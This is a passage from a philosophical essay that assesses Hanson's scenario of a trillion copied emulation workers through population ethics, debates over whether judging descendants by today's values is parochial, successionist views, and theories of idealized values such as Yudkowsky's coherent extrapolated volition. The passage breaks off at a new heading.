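Large populations make the total view very sensitive to small errors about welfare. An observer who watched a worker for a week could hardly tell a life at 0.1 from a life at −0.1, yet the workers' total welfare is 10¹¹ if they average 0.1 and −10¹¹ if they average −0.1. The workers need an average above 0.5 to beat the smaller world on the total view. Suppose a judge is 70% confident that they average 1 and otherwise expects −1. Their expected total is then 4 × 10¹¹, which is less than the smaller world's 5 × 10¹¹.

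A miserable minority can have the same effect. Hanson warned in 1994 that thieves who stole one copy of an emulation could duplicate it millions of times and torture the duplicates to make them work. If 1% of the trillion were at −100 and the rest at 1, the total would be slightly negative. A prosperous minority can also change the total. The Foresight Institute expects some groups to keep a surplus instead of growing to the limit, and suggests that these pockets could be far larger than our whole world. If one in a hundred of the trillion lived at 50, that group would contribute about half as much welfare as all the others together. The same chapter calls more overall cognition a kind of wealth, but on the total view thinking has no value in itself, and adding a trillion miserable thinkers would lower the total.

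The number of lives is also open to dispute, because the workers are copies of only five hundred originals. The online discussion *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* asks whether running two identical simulations of someone for a hundred years is better than running one. The poster accepts Bostrom's argument that two separate copies would then have the same experiences, but treats whether to prefer this as a further question. Copied workers would diverge as soon as they began different tasks, so exact duplicates might be rare. But a judge who gave near-duplicates less than half weight would again prefer the smaller world.

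### What Hanson, Caplan and Alexander disagree about

Hanson counts emulations as people. He has said it sounds good to him to add trillions of them, with lives worth living, to the billions of humans who would exist anyway. He is more tentative in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, where he says that if readers study these descendants in detail and still want to disown them, he cannot confidently say those readers are wrong.

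Caplan welcomes the outcome for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks emulations would not really be conscious. He predicts that they would be enslaved, and that the law would permit it because people feel little sympathy for non-humans. He nevertheless calls his scenario a "great outcome" for anyone who agrees with him about consciousness, because humans would be fabulously rich and safe and emulations would feel no pain.

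This verdict depends on near certainty that the slaves are not conscious. Suppose ten billion humans have lives worth 100 each, for a total of 10¹². If there is a 10% chance that a trillion slaves are conscious and have lives worth −10 each, the expected suffering is also 10¹², which cancels the humans' total. Hanson also doubts that emulations would be slaves. Caplan checked a sample of claims from the book, and Hanson counted twelve real disagreements. Hanson reports in Overcoming Bias that half of them came from Caplan's picture of emulations as robot-like, and he asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who fit that picture.

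Alexander's objection applies even if Hanson is right about welfare. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander grants that it is hard to argue on utilitarian grounds against a world where everyone is happy working eighteen hours a day. But he points out that *Brave New World* also has low crime, full employment and enough food, and says that people have complicated values beyond material security. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that Alexander does not see greater numbers, comfort and lifespan as enough compensation for losing older ways of living. He adds that most of the people we respect tend to be workaholics, so we should be able to find value in emulations who live for their work.

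That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a life of work is worthless, but it is less convincing for the copied workers. We usually admire workaholics for a particular achievement, and each of these workers is one of two billion copies with much the same talents. Evidence that emulations were conscious and happy would undermine Caplan's reason for approval and strengthen Hanson's, but Alexander could accept it without changing his mind.

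### Workers who want to live but are not happy

Even if nearly all emulations wanted to go on living, their lives might not be good. Stuart Armstrong, who has written on the long-term future and AI risk, argues that selection would produce this wish whether or not they were happy. Workers who don't care about continuing would tend to disappear, while those who cling to life and accept a subsistence wage would multiply. Happiness would affect this process only if it affected their work, so the world might fill with unhappy copies that want to go on living.

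Hanson made much the same prediction in 1994, that evolved values would lead most uploads to value life even when it was hard or short. He and Armstrong disagree about what this implies. On a desire theory of well-being, a worker who badly wants to live is getting something she wants, which adds to her well-being. For a hedonist, her wish is very weak evidence of how well her life is going.

For example, suppose that, before selection, 95% of happy people and 50% of unhappy people want to go on living. Learning that someone wants to live then nearly doubles the odds that she is happy. If selection raises both figures to 99.9%, learning this no longer changes the odds.

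Why a worker wishes to go on living also matters. *My attitude towards death* (2022) distinguishes fearing death from loving life and reports that the two feel very different. A worker who loves life probably finds something good in it, but one who merely fears death may refuse to stop even if all her days are bad. Since both keep running, selection need not favour love of life over fear of death.

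Armstrong's argument removes one piece of evidence that the workers would be happy, but it does not show that they would be unhappy. It also weakens Hanson's defence of our ancestors, because natural selection gave them their attachment to life too. When Hanson pressed him on whether he would prefer those ancestors never to have existed, Armstrong answered that he would have chosen better lives for them over a larger number of them.

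Asking workers which hours they would skip also doesn't reliably show which hours are worse than nothing. Many people would skip a dull flight if they could wake up at their destination, but would sit through it if the alternative were to die at the airport. They want to skip it because they expect something better afterwards.

### Copies that end after a few hours

Hanson's spurs raise the question of whether ending a copy is a death. If a worker copies herself in the morning and the copy ends that evening, the original lives on, lacking only the copy's experience of that day. Alexander reports Hanson's view that emulations would be unusually relaxed about this. With a thousand other copies around, going to sleep and not waking up might feel like handing over to another version of oneself. Hanson has compared ending a spur to enjoying a party and later forgetting it.

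The comparison with the forgetful party guest works best when the copy is only a few hours old. It works badly for a copy who has spent ten years apart from her original, made her own friends and learned things that nobody else knows. Even the young copy differs from the guest in that she does not wake up the next day. Little is lost if what matters is that somebody with the same memories and character carries on. But if each stream of experience matters separately, the copy loses whatever future she would have had.

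We cannot infer from the copies' calm which view is right. Some emulations will believe that deletion is harmless, and they are the ones who will volunteer for short tasks. Employers would then have short-task copies, or spurs, who do not mind ending, and long-term workers who badly want to continue. Selection would produce both attitudes because each suits its job, whichever view of death is correct.

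On the total view, replacing a worker with an equally happy one makes no difference. Dividing a career among many copies doesn't change the total either, provided the hours feel the same. On the average and critical-level views, the result depends on whether each copy counts as a separate life. Take a worker whose forty-year life has a welfare of 1, and suppose a new copy lives each of its 14,600 days instead. The total is still 1, but the average falls to about 0.00007. With a critical level of 2 per life, the value falls from −1 to −29,199. A defender of the critical-level view could remove this difference by setting the level per hour of life, but would then be judging hours instead of lives.

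Some of the good things in a life also take more than a day. Alexander describes a surgeon who has one full night's sleep and is then copied from that rested state for every shift, with each tired copy deleted. Her copies might perform a million operations, but none would remember a patient from an earlier shift. No copy lives long enough to have much friendship, learning or career progress. Someone who values those things will count this as a loss, though a hedonist who adds up the pleasure in the copies' hours may find nothing missing.

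## Whether it is parochial to judge descendants by our values

Someone who thinks less of the copied workers' world because it has no friendship or art is judging it by today's values. A critic may call this parochial, because our values are one stage in a long history and earlier generations were just as sure of theirs. If the critic is right, most objections to a competitive future lose their force, though not the objection that its inhabitants might suffer.

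### The argument from our ancestors

The charge usually rests on a comparison with the past:

1. Our ancestors would have disliked much of what we value.
2. It was not a catastrophe that our values replaced theirs.
3. Our descendants will stand to us as we stand to our ancestors.
4. So it would not be a catastrophe if their values replaced ours.

Hanson supports the first premise with a list of changes that would have upset ancient people. We no longer worship their gods or defer to our elders, and we put romance ahead of duty to family. He gave this list to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, in a conversation that Lantz paraphrases. Mowshowitz thinks an ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock, approve of our health and houses, and come to accept many of our attitudes, including our rejection of slavery. Mowshowitz himself would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilization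 that had the values of China in 2000 BC.

If Mowshowitz is right, the past offers little reassurance about the loss that people fear. Much that both sides care about survived even large changes in the past, so those changes are a poor guide to one that would leave almost nothing of the old values.

The argument also shifts perspective. Its second premise is true by our values and concerns a change from which we gained, while its conclusion concerns one in which we lose. A devout Athenian who foresaw the end of sacrifices to Athena could reasonably have called it a disaster, and the fact that we are glad of it does not show that he was wrong by his own standards.

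Our gladness is also not good evidence that the change was an improvement. Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad the process that formed them did not produce people with other values instead. If we accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we had not prevented that future. Suppose a generation approves of the changes that produced it 95% of the time when they were good and 90% when they were bad. Someone who starts at even odds and learns that the generation approves should then be only about 51% confident that the changes were good.

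Carlsmith's test is whether the Greeks, once they understood our reasons, would be glad they had not made us more like themselves. Aristotle defended slavery, but if hearing the case against it would have changed his mind, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson, however, holds that reasoning had little to do with how values changed, and Carlsmith takes him to mean that the Greeks would still be horrified by us after full reflection. On that reading, the Greek example suggests that our descendants would horrify us too, however well we understood them, and it gives us no reason to welcome them.

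These replies do not refute a more modest argument. The ancient Greeks were confident and wrong about slavery, so some of our own convictions are probably wrong too. This is a reason to hold our values less firmly and try to correct them, but it does not make all sets of values equally good.

Another argument is based on fairness. Hanson asks why our descendants should not choose what they become, as we do, and compares us to people in 1960 trying to decide what all future computers would be like. This is an objection to controlling descendants rather than to judging them. A father can think his daughter is wasting her life and still think it would be wrong to stop her. Even the objection to control is less clear for people who do not exist yet. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create someone with worthless aims. If you divert it to a button that creates someone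 else, you have not brainwashed anybody. He admits that trying to control the values of future people still makes him uncomfortable.

Any judge has to start from some values. In *Destiny and Desire*, the philosopher Blackford (2021) considers people who could enhance themselves far beyond human limits and would then assess that decision by different values. He finds it plausible that we can only act on the values we have now. He adds that these already include some openness to change, which often makes the problem manageable in everyday life, but less so for a change this large.

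### Artificial minds as descendants

The third premise looks weakest when the descendants are machines, and Hanson has done most to defend it there. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes our readiness to treat AIs as "other" partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change. In his later Quillette essay, he compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to keep everybody on Earth because space is bigger and its settlers would eventually dominate. There are no space people yet, so there is no rival group to resist, and we would only be deciding whether some of our descendants could live there. Hanson thinks the same is true of the wider range of minds we could create.

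Hanson generalizes the idea by distinguishing fertile factions from infertile ones. Supporting a fertile faction, such as your family or your region, helps spread your genes or your ideas. He thinks favouring biological minds over artificial ones does neither. In *Fertile Factions*, he suggests that people support infertile factions because they carry over a habit that makes sense for fertile ones.

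Mowshowitz replied that the line between biological and artificial minds may still be a useful proxy, if crossing it would probably make us lose other things we care about. Whether it would is a question of fact. Hanson expects AIs to inherit much of our culture, but Carlsmith thinks he too quickly infers that AIs will have values like ours from the claim that companies will train them to fit into a human economy. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson points out that anyone who fears AIs much more than future humans must believe that human descendants would be far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, even if culture changed much faster. He reasonably asks how sure they are of that.

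Even if Hanson is right that artificial minds are our descendants, descent comes in degrees and does not guarantee that anything in particular survives. Tapeworms are descended from free-living flatworms that had guts, but they lost theirs after they began to live inside other animals. A civilization descended from ours could lose music in much the same way.

### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

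Hanson's more recent writing makes his position less clear. He now worries about what he calls cultural drift, a narrower idea than value drift, which is change in a culture's norms that selection no longer corrects. When there were many small and separate cultures, one that adopted a harmful norm might soon disappear. Today's few large, connected cultures can hold harmful norms for a long time before suffering the consequences. Hanson regards birth rates too low to replace the population as a symptom of this drift.

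*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on this change of mood, quotes him as saying that he can no longer stay loyal to his culture, including its key norms. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, the podcast host Faggella summarizes his warning that the present world order will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive one.

His proposed remedies involve a good deal of steering. In *The End of Culture*, he says we must learn to manage cultures, adopt more competent systems of government, and change common values so that people care more about adaptation. He thinks changing values is the hardest. He suggests it might work nearly as well if people cared about goals that a collapse would delay, such as a million people living in space.

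*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* describes a solution that would require less persuasion. People seem more willing to let capitalism run the world of AIs than their own, and capitalism might select strongly enough there to end the drift. Hanson thinks this could fail if people loved AIs enough to shield them from the market, or feared them enough to tie them to human culture. A commenter asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

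The writer who asked why we should control our descendants' values also wants to change what people value now, and thinks some ways for values to change are bad. These positions are consistent if his loyalty is to a lineage, because strange descendants who flourish would continue it, while drift in values might end it. But then he too is judging the future by a standard, and few people share it. Like his critics, he also wants to save some cherished parts of present culture from successors who might discard them, though he and his critics disagree about which parts to save.

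### Successionism

Successionists hold that it would be acceptable or good for non-human successors to replace humanity. The best-known image of this idea, intelligent machines as our "mind children", comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give these machines every advantage and bow out when we have nothing more to contribute. The idea has followers in the AI industry. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports a researcher's memory of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. This anecdote is evidence that some people express such views, but it doesn't show how many believe them.

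Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training computers by reward, urged people in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, to prepare for AI to succeed humanity rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview he gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable: humanity has no single authority that could decide to stop, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

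Sutton's argument is close to a forecast of a competitive future. Even if every step is correct and succession will happen, that does not make it good. Sutton also says that we can choose to see the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, but whether pride would be appropriate depends on what they were like.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. He thinks we may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, including traits that would give them better lives than ours. He concludes that, because the planet's resources are limited, we should bring about our own extinction and leave those resources to them.

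Shiller's argument relies on a judgement by people living now about what makes a life good, so it does not support the charge that our values are parochial. It only rules out favouring a life because it is human. Someone who set our values aside would have no reason to accept that the replacements' lives were better. The argument also assumes that somebody designs the successors to live well, but competition could produce successors that nobody designed for that purpose. If each copied worker's life is only barely good, replacing us with them would create many more lives, but none better than ours.

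### What Katja Grace wants to keep

The AI researcher Katja Grace told Hanson that it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produced nothing she thinks is good. Hanson asked, in effect, what those good things would have to be. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson pointed out that people have changed their values about family, work, religion and much else. Grace suggested that people had mostly changed how they pursue a stable core of values, such as experiencing happiness. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

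Grace then distinguishes between what she enjoys and whether she enjoys anything at all. She likes broccoli and would not mind if her tastes changed, but she would mind if she no longer cared about having food she liked. As an example of a bad change, she gives AIs that only want to make a profit. Hanson says that people want profit too, and can't tell whether they want it in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make a profit. He asks how we could tell that an AI's goals are wrong if we don't know which of our own goals are fundamental.

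Grace answers that she isn't sure what she fundamentally cares about, but she would not like a world where all that happened was a number in a ledger getting bigger. She would want somebody to be enjoying it. Hanson thinks this might be cheap to arrange. He suggests people would pay at least 5% more for an assistant or a cook that had experiences, so manufacturers could add an "experience" module. Grace doubts conscious joy is so easy to add, and thinks customers might prefer servants without it. Her doubt matters more in a competitive economy, where many buyers would be firms looking for the cheapest worker.

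Hanson's hardest question is how abstractly to describe what we value. You might not mind if people forgot a particular song, as long as they still liked hip hop. You might accept the end of hip hop if there were still music, or even the end of music if people still enjoyed something complex and difficult that left room for skill. Hanson sees no principle for stopping at any one level. Grace replies that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

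Her reply doesn't say where to stop, but she doesn't need an exact answer. One grain of sand is not a heap, even though nobody knows how many grains make one. A ledger that nobody enjoys fails at every level on Hanson's list. His question is a much better objection to people who insist on the specifically human version of something. He complained to Aaronson about people who say it is not enough for future beings to love and laugh unless they do it our way. That view does seem parochial, but many of his critics don't hold it. A person can care about happiness or love without caring whether those who have it are human, and Carlsmith notes that people such as Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs and don't mind that AIs are made of silicon.

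### Loyalty to humans and to what already exists

Some philosophers defend a special concern for human beings, as Bernard Williams did in *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006, after his death. Critics often say that humans have no special importance in the universe. Williams replies that nothing is important to the universe, so calling us unimportant from its point of view makes no more sense than calling us important. He argues that we care about humans and other animals from a human point of view because we have no other.

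Williams also rejects the comparison with racism. Racists usually feel a need to claim that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous, but "he's a human being" is an ordinary reason to help someone and needs no further justification. Williams imagines well-meaning, fair-minded aliens who come to know us well and conclude that it would be better to remove us. If a human sided with the aliens because their reasons were impartial, Williams thinks it would be fair to ask whose side that person was on. Shiller's proposal is much the same, except that humans would build the beings that replace them.

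A nationalist could put that question to a neighbour who hides a refugee, and feeling loyal does not show that the loyalty is justified. Williams is more convincing when he says that our standards are inevitably human but need not favour humans. Blackford similarly says that our standards can come from our nature without requiring us to leave it unchanged. He cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who thinks we can judge human nature itself to be a mixture of good and bad.

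In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher on the left, argued that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it beyond the amount of value it contains. If we swapped it for something slightly better, we would be treating it as a mere container for value. He did not want his Oxford college, All Souls, to lose its character, even if it became a better institution. The reason to keep existing things can be outweighed, and Cohen did not apply it to injustice, so his argument would not have justified keeping slavery.

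Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 and the future of Shiller's replacements is worth 110. Someone who only compares the totals will choose the replacements, but someone who agrees with Cohen may refuse unless the replacements' future is worth far more, perhaps 1,000. On this view, Shiller's "small cost" leaves out the large loss of humanity itself.

Cohen's argument works best for particular things that exist today, such as living people, languages and institutions. It applies less clearly to friendships nobody has formed yet, although friendship might count as an existing practice that ends if nobody takes it up. The argument also does not settle whether the newcomers would have good lives. Someone could accept it, grieve for what was lost, and still think the world had improved overall.

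### Species, lineage and values in the copied workers' world

Someone might object to the copied workers because they are not biological humans. The charge of parochialism is strongest against this objection, because the workers are conscious and their minds are copied from human brains. One way to test for this partiality is to imagine a trillion biological humans on an enormous planet who are just as contented and work equally long hours. A judge who objects to the digital world but not to this one is objecting to the hardware. Williams might not support that objection, since it is unclear whether he would have counted minds with human memories and characters as outsiders.

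Loyalty to a lineage leads to a more awkward result for Hanson. The copied workers are descendants of the five hundred originals in the fullest sense, but they descend from everyone else only through a shared culture, and they have kept little of it except the part concerned with work. In Quillette, Hanson allows that some hostility to settling space might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to it. Nearly everyone alive is in that position with respect to the copied workers. By his own account of which loyalties make evolutionary sense, billions of people have a reason to oppose this future and a few hundred have a reason to support it. But these reasons concern only who wins and who loses, so a judge of the world's moral worth should set them aside.

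Most of the objections to the workers' world have been about values, and the charge of parochialism has some force against a judge who looks only for familiar forms of what we value. A worker who repairs software with the same nine colleagues for years may have something that does much of what friendship does for us. Her pleasure in a neat solution may be close to a listener's pleasure in a fugue. A judge should look for such things before concluding that they are absent.

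If some of the things we value really are absent from the lives of these future workers, calling the judge parochial does not change that. We judge people we know in a similar way. If a friend worked every waking hour and took no interest in anyone, we might think his life lacked something even though he was content, and we would not change our minds on learning that he came from another country. But we also value contentment. If the workers are as content as they say, their world has an enormous amount of one thing that people today care about and very little of several others.

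## Judging by the values we would hold after reflection

A judge can answer much of the charge of parochialism by using idealized values, the ones we would hold if we knew more and had thought harder. He can admit that the copied workers may be right about something he has missed, as later generations were right about slavery. But he does not have to approve of whatever his descendants come to want. If he learned everything about Grace's ever-growing ledger and still saw nothing good in it, his descendants' devotion to it would not make it good by his standard.

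### From wants to informed wants

Loeb (1995) describes two intuitions behind theories of this kind. One is that a person's good must be connected to what can move her. The other is that the motives she would have if fully informed are better than those she has while mistaken or ignorant. For example, if a man reaches for a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin, we can't infer from his motive what is good for him.

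In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989), the philosopher David Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, meaning when we imagine it as fully as we can. To value something, for Lewis, is to want to want it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't wants it without valuing it. "We" means the speaker and everyone with the same dispositions, so if people differ deeply, there may be no single answer for all of them. To judge the copied workers this way, you would imagine their days in full detail and then ask whether you wanted to want such a life.

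In Peter Railton's version, your good is what you would want your actual self to want if you were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. The informed self acts as an adviser because what it wants for itself may not suit you. An informed self who knew every street in a city would not need a map, but would want you to carry one.

### Extrapolating a whole species

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extends the idea from one person to humanity. He proposed it as a goal for a superintelligent AI, but it can also serve as a standard for judging a future. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A gives him what he asked for but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the deeper sense his volition.

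For Yudkowsky, humanity's volition is what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The third condition corrects for unwanted motives as well as factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that Steve is dangerous. Fred also hopes to become a person who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The last condition is included because people form their values in the company of others, so extrapolating a person in isolation would be a poor guide to what they might become.

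Yudkowsky names three problems that can arise when extrapolating people's volitions. The result may be unpredictable (spread), contradict itself (muddle), or be something present people could hardly understand (distance). He doesn't combine volitions by majority vote, since a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%. He also asks for much more certainty before acting on "do this" than on "don't do that". If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, we should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but we probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

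He partly withdrew these rules in the same paper. He feared that if changing the procedure required compromise, people might never escape a poor first version, so he wanted a procedure that could rewrite or replace itself.

The proposal also gives a reason to distrust first impressions. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led to such marriages. He thinks even a very good future is certain to contain something that horrifies us. A judge's horror at the copied workers therefore counts for little until we know whether the judge would still feel it after understanding their lives. But bad futures would horrify us too, so the horror isn't evidence that a future is good.

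### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticizes the ideal of a viewpoint from which a person could compare all the lives open to her. Rosati argues that people understand a life through their own temperament and abilities. Someone who keeps the same temperament while considering a life of solitary prayer and a life of parties will misunderstand at least one of them. If she takes on a suitable temperament for each, she will understand both in turn, but she will have no stable character from which to compare them.

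David Sobel reaches a similar conclusion by asking how the adviser would get the information. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones, and she can experience each thing for the first time only once. If someone wipes her memory after each life and restores all the memories at the end, a single mind has to weigh thousands of lives that felt quite different from the inside. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further point that full information removes limits that help to shape how we value things at all. A being whom nothing could surprise might not see the appeal of exploration. Sobel also worried that the adviser might find our ordinary lives so poor that she would wish us dead, as some people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. The copied workers would be especially vulnerable to this contempt.

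Rosati also objects that your fully informed self may lack authority over you, because full information might turn you into someone whose advice you have no reason to take. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, reports her claim that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. According to Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati complains that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals belong among her motives. This answer helps in the case of a spiteful woman who already wishes to be kind, but it helps less when the new information would change the ideals themselves.

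One reply to Sobel is that the adviser can study an abstract model of each life without living it. This avoids the problem with memory, but it assumes that a description can convey what matters about an experience. Another reply replaces the single adviser with a parliament of simulated versions of the person, who start from different ages, develop along different paths, and then vote and trade with one another. This removes the need for a single viewpoint, but the parliament needs rules, and different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes.

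### Rival procedures with rival results

Carlsmith was long inclined to accept the view that idealized attitudes determine what is valuable, and his essay on the limits of that view generalizes this problem. Human beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together. If a person's goals were stored separately, we could give the person more knowledge and intelligence without changing those goals. Because they are not, the idealization has to produce the goals as well as serve them.

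We can't pick the best procedure of reflection by checking which one reaches the right answer, because the procedure is supposed to determine that answer. According to a passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, an online post about Sobel's work, the usual view is that the ideal response constitutes the facts about value and does not merely track them. Someone who believes in independent moral truth can treat reflection as a way of finding it, so they have something to check the answer against, at least in principle.

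Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists without using falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would work on her too. Her ideal self is supposed to know everything, so it has presumably read the novel. She needs to know whether the novel would enlighten or brainwash her, but either way, after reading it she would say it had enlightened her.

The same doubt grows with the adviser's intelligence. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. That world isn't conscious, and the adviser can only say that it is a bit like happiness. The adviser tells him that creating a world full of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith can't tell whether the adviser is wise or just alien to him.

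He considers three ways to choose between procedures. The facts about the world don't seem to settle the choice, since they don't determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Our present attitudes might settle it, but they conflict, and relying on them would put our views about procedure beyond criticism. Choosing by our idealized attitudes is circular. It is also not enough that the people who came out of a procedure would approve of it, because brainwashing that left its victims grateful would pass that test, as would competition that left people glad to care only about work.

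The usual reply is that most sensible procedures might converge, or might at least agree on a good deal. Carlsmith notes that hardly any of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so even if those selves disagreed about everything else. One reader suggested proceeding in small steps, such as first removing danger and exhaustion, with each improved self approving the next step. Another pointed out that people who already hold firm convictions have something to lose by deferring to a procedure nobody understands well. Carlsmith ends by treating his ideal selves as advisers whom he may follow or ignore.

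His objections damage a theory meant to give an exact answer about every future, but a judge comparing futures needs less than that. If almost every reasonable procedure would lead us to condemn a world of hidden misery, the judge can rely on that verdict even while the procedures give different answers about how much friendship matters. The judge can't assume that the remaining disagreements are minor, though, since small differences in values might eliminate most of what a future could be worth.

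### Change by argument and change by copying

Two civilizations could end up with the same values by different routes. In both, few emulations care about friendship. In the first, they argued about it for centuries, tried living with and without it, and can explain why they found life better without it. In the second, 1% of emulations originally didn't care about friendship, and this group grew 10% faster than the others in each round of copying. After a hundred rounds it makes up more than 99% of the population, although no one has changed their mind.

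The first history gives us some reason to defer. People who began with values like ours were persuaded by considerations we haven't met, which is evidence that those considerations might persuade us too. The second is evidence only that minds without friends took fewer resources to run or did more work. Bostrom argues that agents don't deserve their victory just because they are fitter. He imagines a plague that kills all mammals. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody should conclude that their victory was good.

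In real histories, values change through a mix of reflection and unthinking processes. An argument may spread because it is catchy, and experience may change people by wearing them down. One proposed test is whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content, as a drug or a gifted orator might. But people also come to love whichever town they grew up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. An unthinking process can also have a good result, since copying might happen to spread a trait that we would endorse after reflection. The process is evidence about the outcome, but anyone who can examine the outcome directly should give more weight to what they find.

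Assadi observes that choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than selection does, partly because technology changes too fast for any one set of practices to take over. If progress slowed and selection had time to shape people's values, a society that began to reflect only afterwards could reason perfectly and still never value friendship again.

Bostrom suggests that safety pacts could protect individuals against unwanted changes to their minds. Before altering your mind, you give people you trust the power to reverse the alteration if they believe it changed you in a way you would not have approved of beforehand. An emulation could give this power to an unaltered copy of herself for a fixed period. Suppose a worker has her boredom removed so that she can check figures for longer. A year later, her copy might find that she has also lost interest in her friends, and reverse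 the change.

A pact like this depends on what the overseer knows. If Aristotle had come to reject slavery, an earlier copy of him who had not heard the arguments might have disapproved and restored his old opinion. A better pact would let the copy hear the reasons first, but then the copy might change as well. Pacts are also expensive where wages only just cover the hardware, because an overseer who does no other work roughly doubles a worker's hardware rent while the pact lasts. Workers without overseers would be cheaper to employ and would be copied more. Bostrom offers the pacts only as an idea worth exploring, and he doubts that a society could prevent every unwelcome kind of agent from arising without becoming completely static.

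### The copied workers under three procedures

The first step is to give the judge more information. He learns how the workers feel, how they treat their colleagues, and why employers copied these five hundred people. If many of the workers have lasting ties with workmates, his main objection weakens. If their contentment is only a trained manner of speaking, he will think much worse of their world. But if the contentment is real and the friendships are absent, he knows exactly what the workers have and lack and still has to decide how much their contentment makes up for the missing friendships, so his verdict will probably stay as mixed as it was.

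If he lives as a worker for ten years instead, he will probably approve. To feel the workers' contentment himself, he has to stop missing his friends, and by then he has lost the concern that made him object. He may have gained insight, or he may merely have adapted to what was available. A fairer trial would also give a worker ten years of leisure, music and company. If both of them preferred the fuller life, the judge would have good evidence against the workers' world. If each preferred the life they had led most recently, the result would mostly reflect the order in which they had lived the two lives.

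Agreement among many people gives a third result, which depends on who takes part. The trillion workers outnumber the eight billion or so people alive today by about 125 to one, but if each original had one vote, the workers would have only five hundred votes. Yudkowsky would begin with the people who exist now and let their extrapolated volition decide whom to add. Even then, the group may have no collective ranking. *Aggregating moral preferences* discusses what the moral facts would be if idealized advisers still ranked the options differently. Suppose three equal groups of advisers compare the workers' world, the smaller and richer world, and a reformed world with half as many workers and free evenings.

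| Main concern | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of happy lives | Workers' world | Reformed world | Smaller world |
| Friendship | Reformed world | Smaller world | Workers' world |
| Avoiding frustrated wishes | Smaller world | Workers' world | Reformed world |

The last group fears that a little leisure would leave the workers wanting more. Two groups out of three prefer the workers' world to the reformed one, two prefer the reformed world to the smaller one, and two prefer the smaller world to the workers' world, so majority voting produces a cycle. The advisers might still all agree that nobody should make the workers' world permanent before finding out whether the workers are really content.

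With this much freedom in choosing a procedure, we can easily build in the preferences we already have. A judge who loves music may say that anyone who reflected properly would love it too, and that any mind that doesn't love it hasn't finished reflecting. Less obviously, he may ask for an adviser who is calm, empathetic and unbiased, when each of these words can imply a view about what matters. An admirer of the workers can do the same by requiring people to try the workers' life for long enough to change anyone's mind.

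As a useful precaution, Yudkowsky imagines that people whose morals he finds appalling are designing the procedure and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. He asks what advice he would give them, then follows it himself. He couldn't tell them to adopt his values, because they would refuse, so the advice has to be general enough to correct errors that its followers don't know they are making. A judge of the copied workers could likewise agree on the length of the trial and the list of advisers with someone who expects the opposite verdict, before either of them knows the result.

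## Whether competing civilizations would come to know and follow moral truth

Because different methods of reflection can give different answers, a judge may want a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's reflection. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, the copied workers' world is good or bad as a matter of fact, and the judge and the workers could both be mistaken about it. If clever minds also discover moral truths much as they discover truths of physics, our descendants might end up with better values than ours even though competition set their course and nobody chose it.

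This hope depends on four claims:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. Sufficiently capable minds would find them.
3. Minds that found them would want to act on them.
4. Minds that acted on them would not lose out to rivals that didn't.

If someone gives each of the four claims a 70% chance, assuming that the ones above it are true, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. This is the chance that knowledge of moral truth would guide our descendants. The future might still go well if one of the claims failed, because what wins might happen to be good.

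### Whether capable minds would agree

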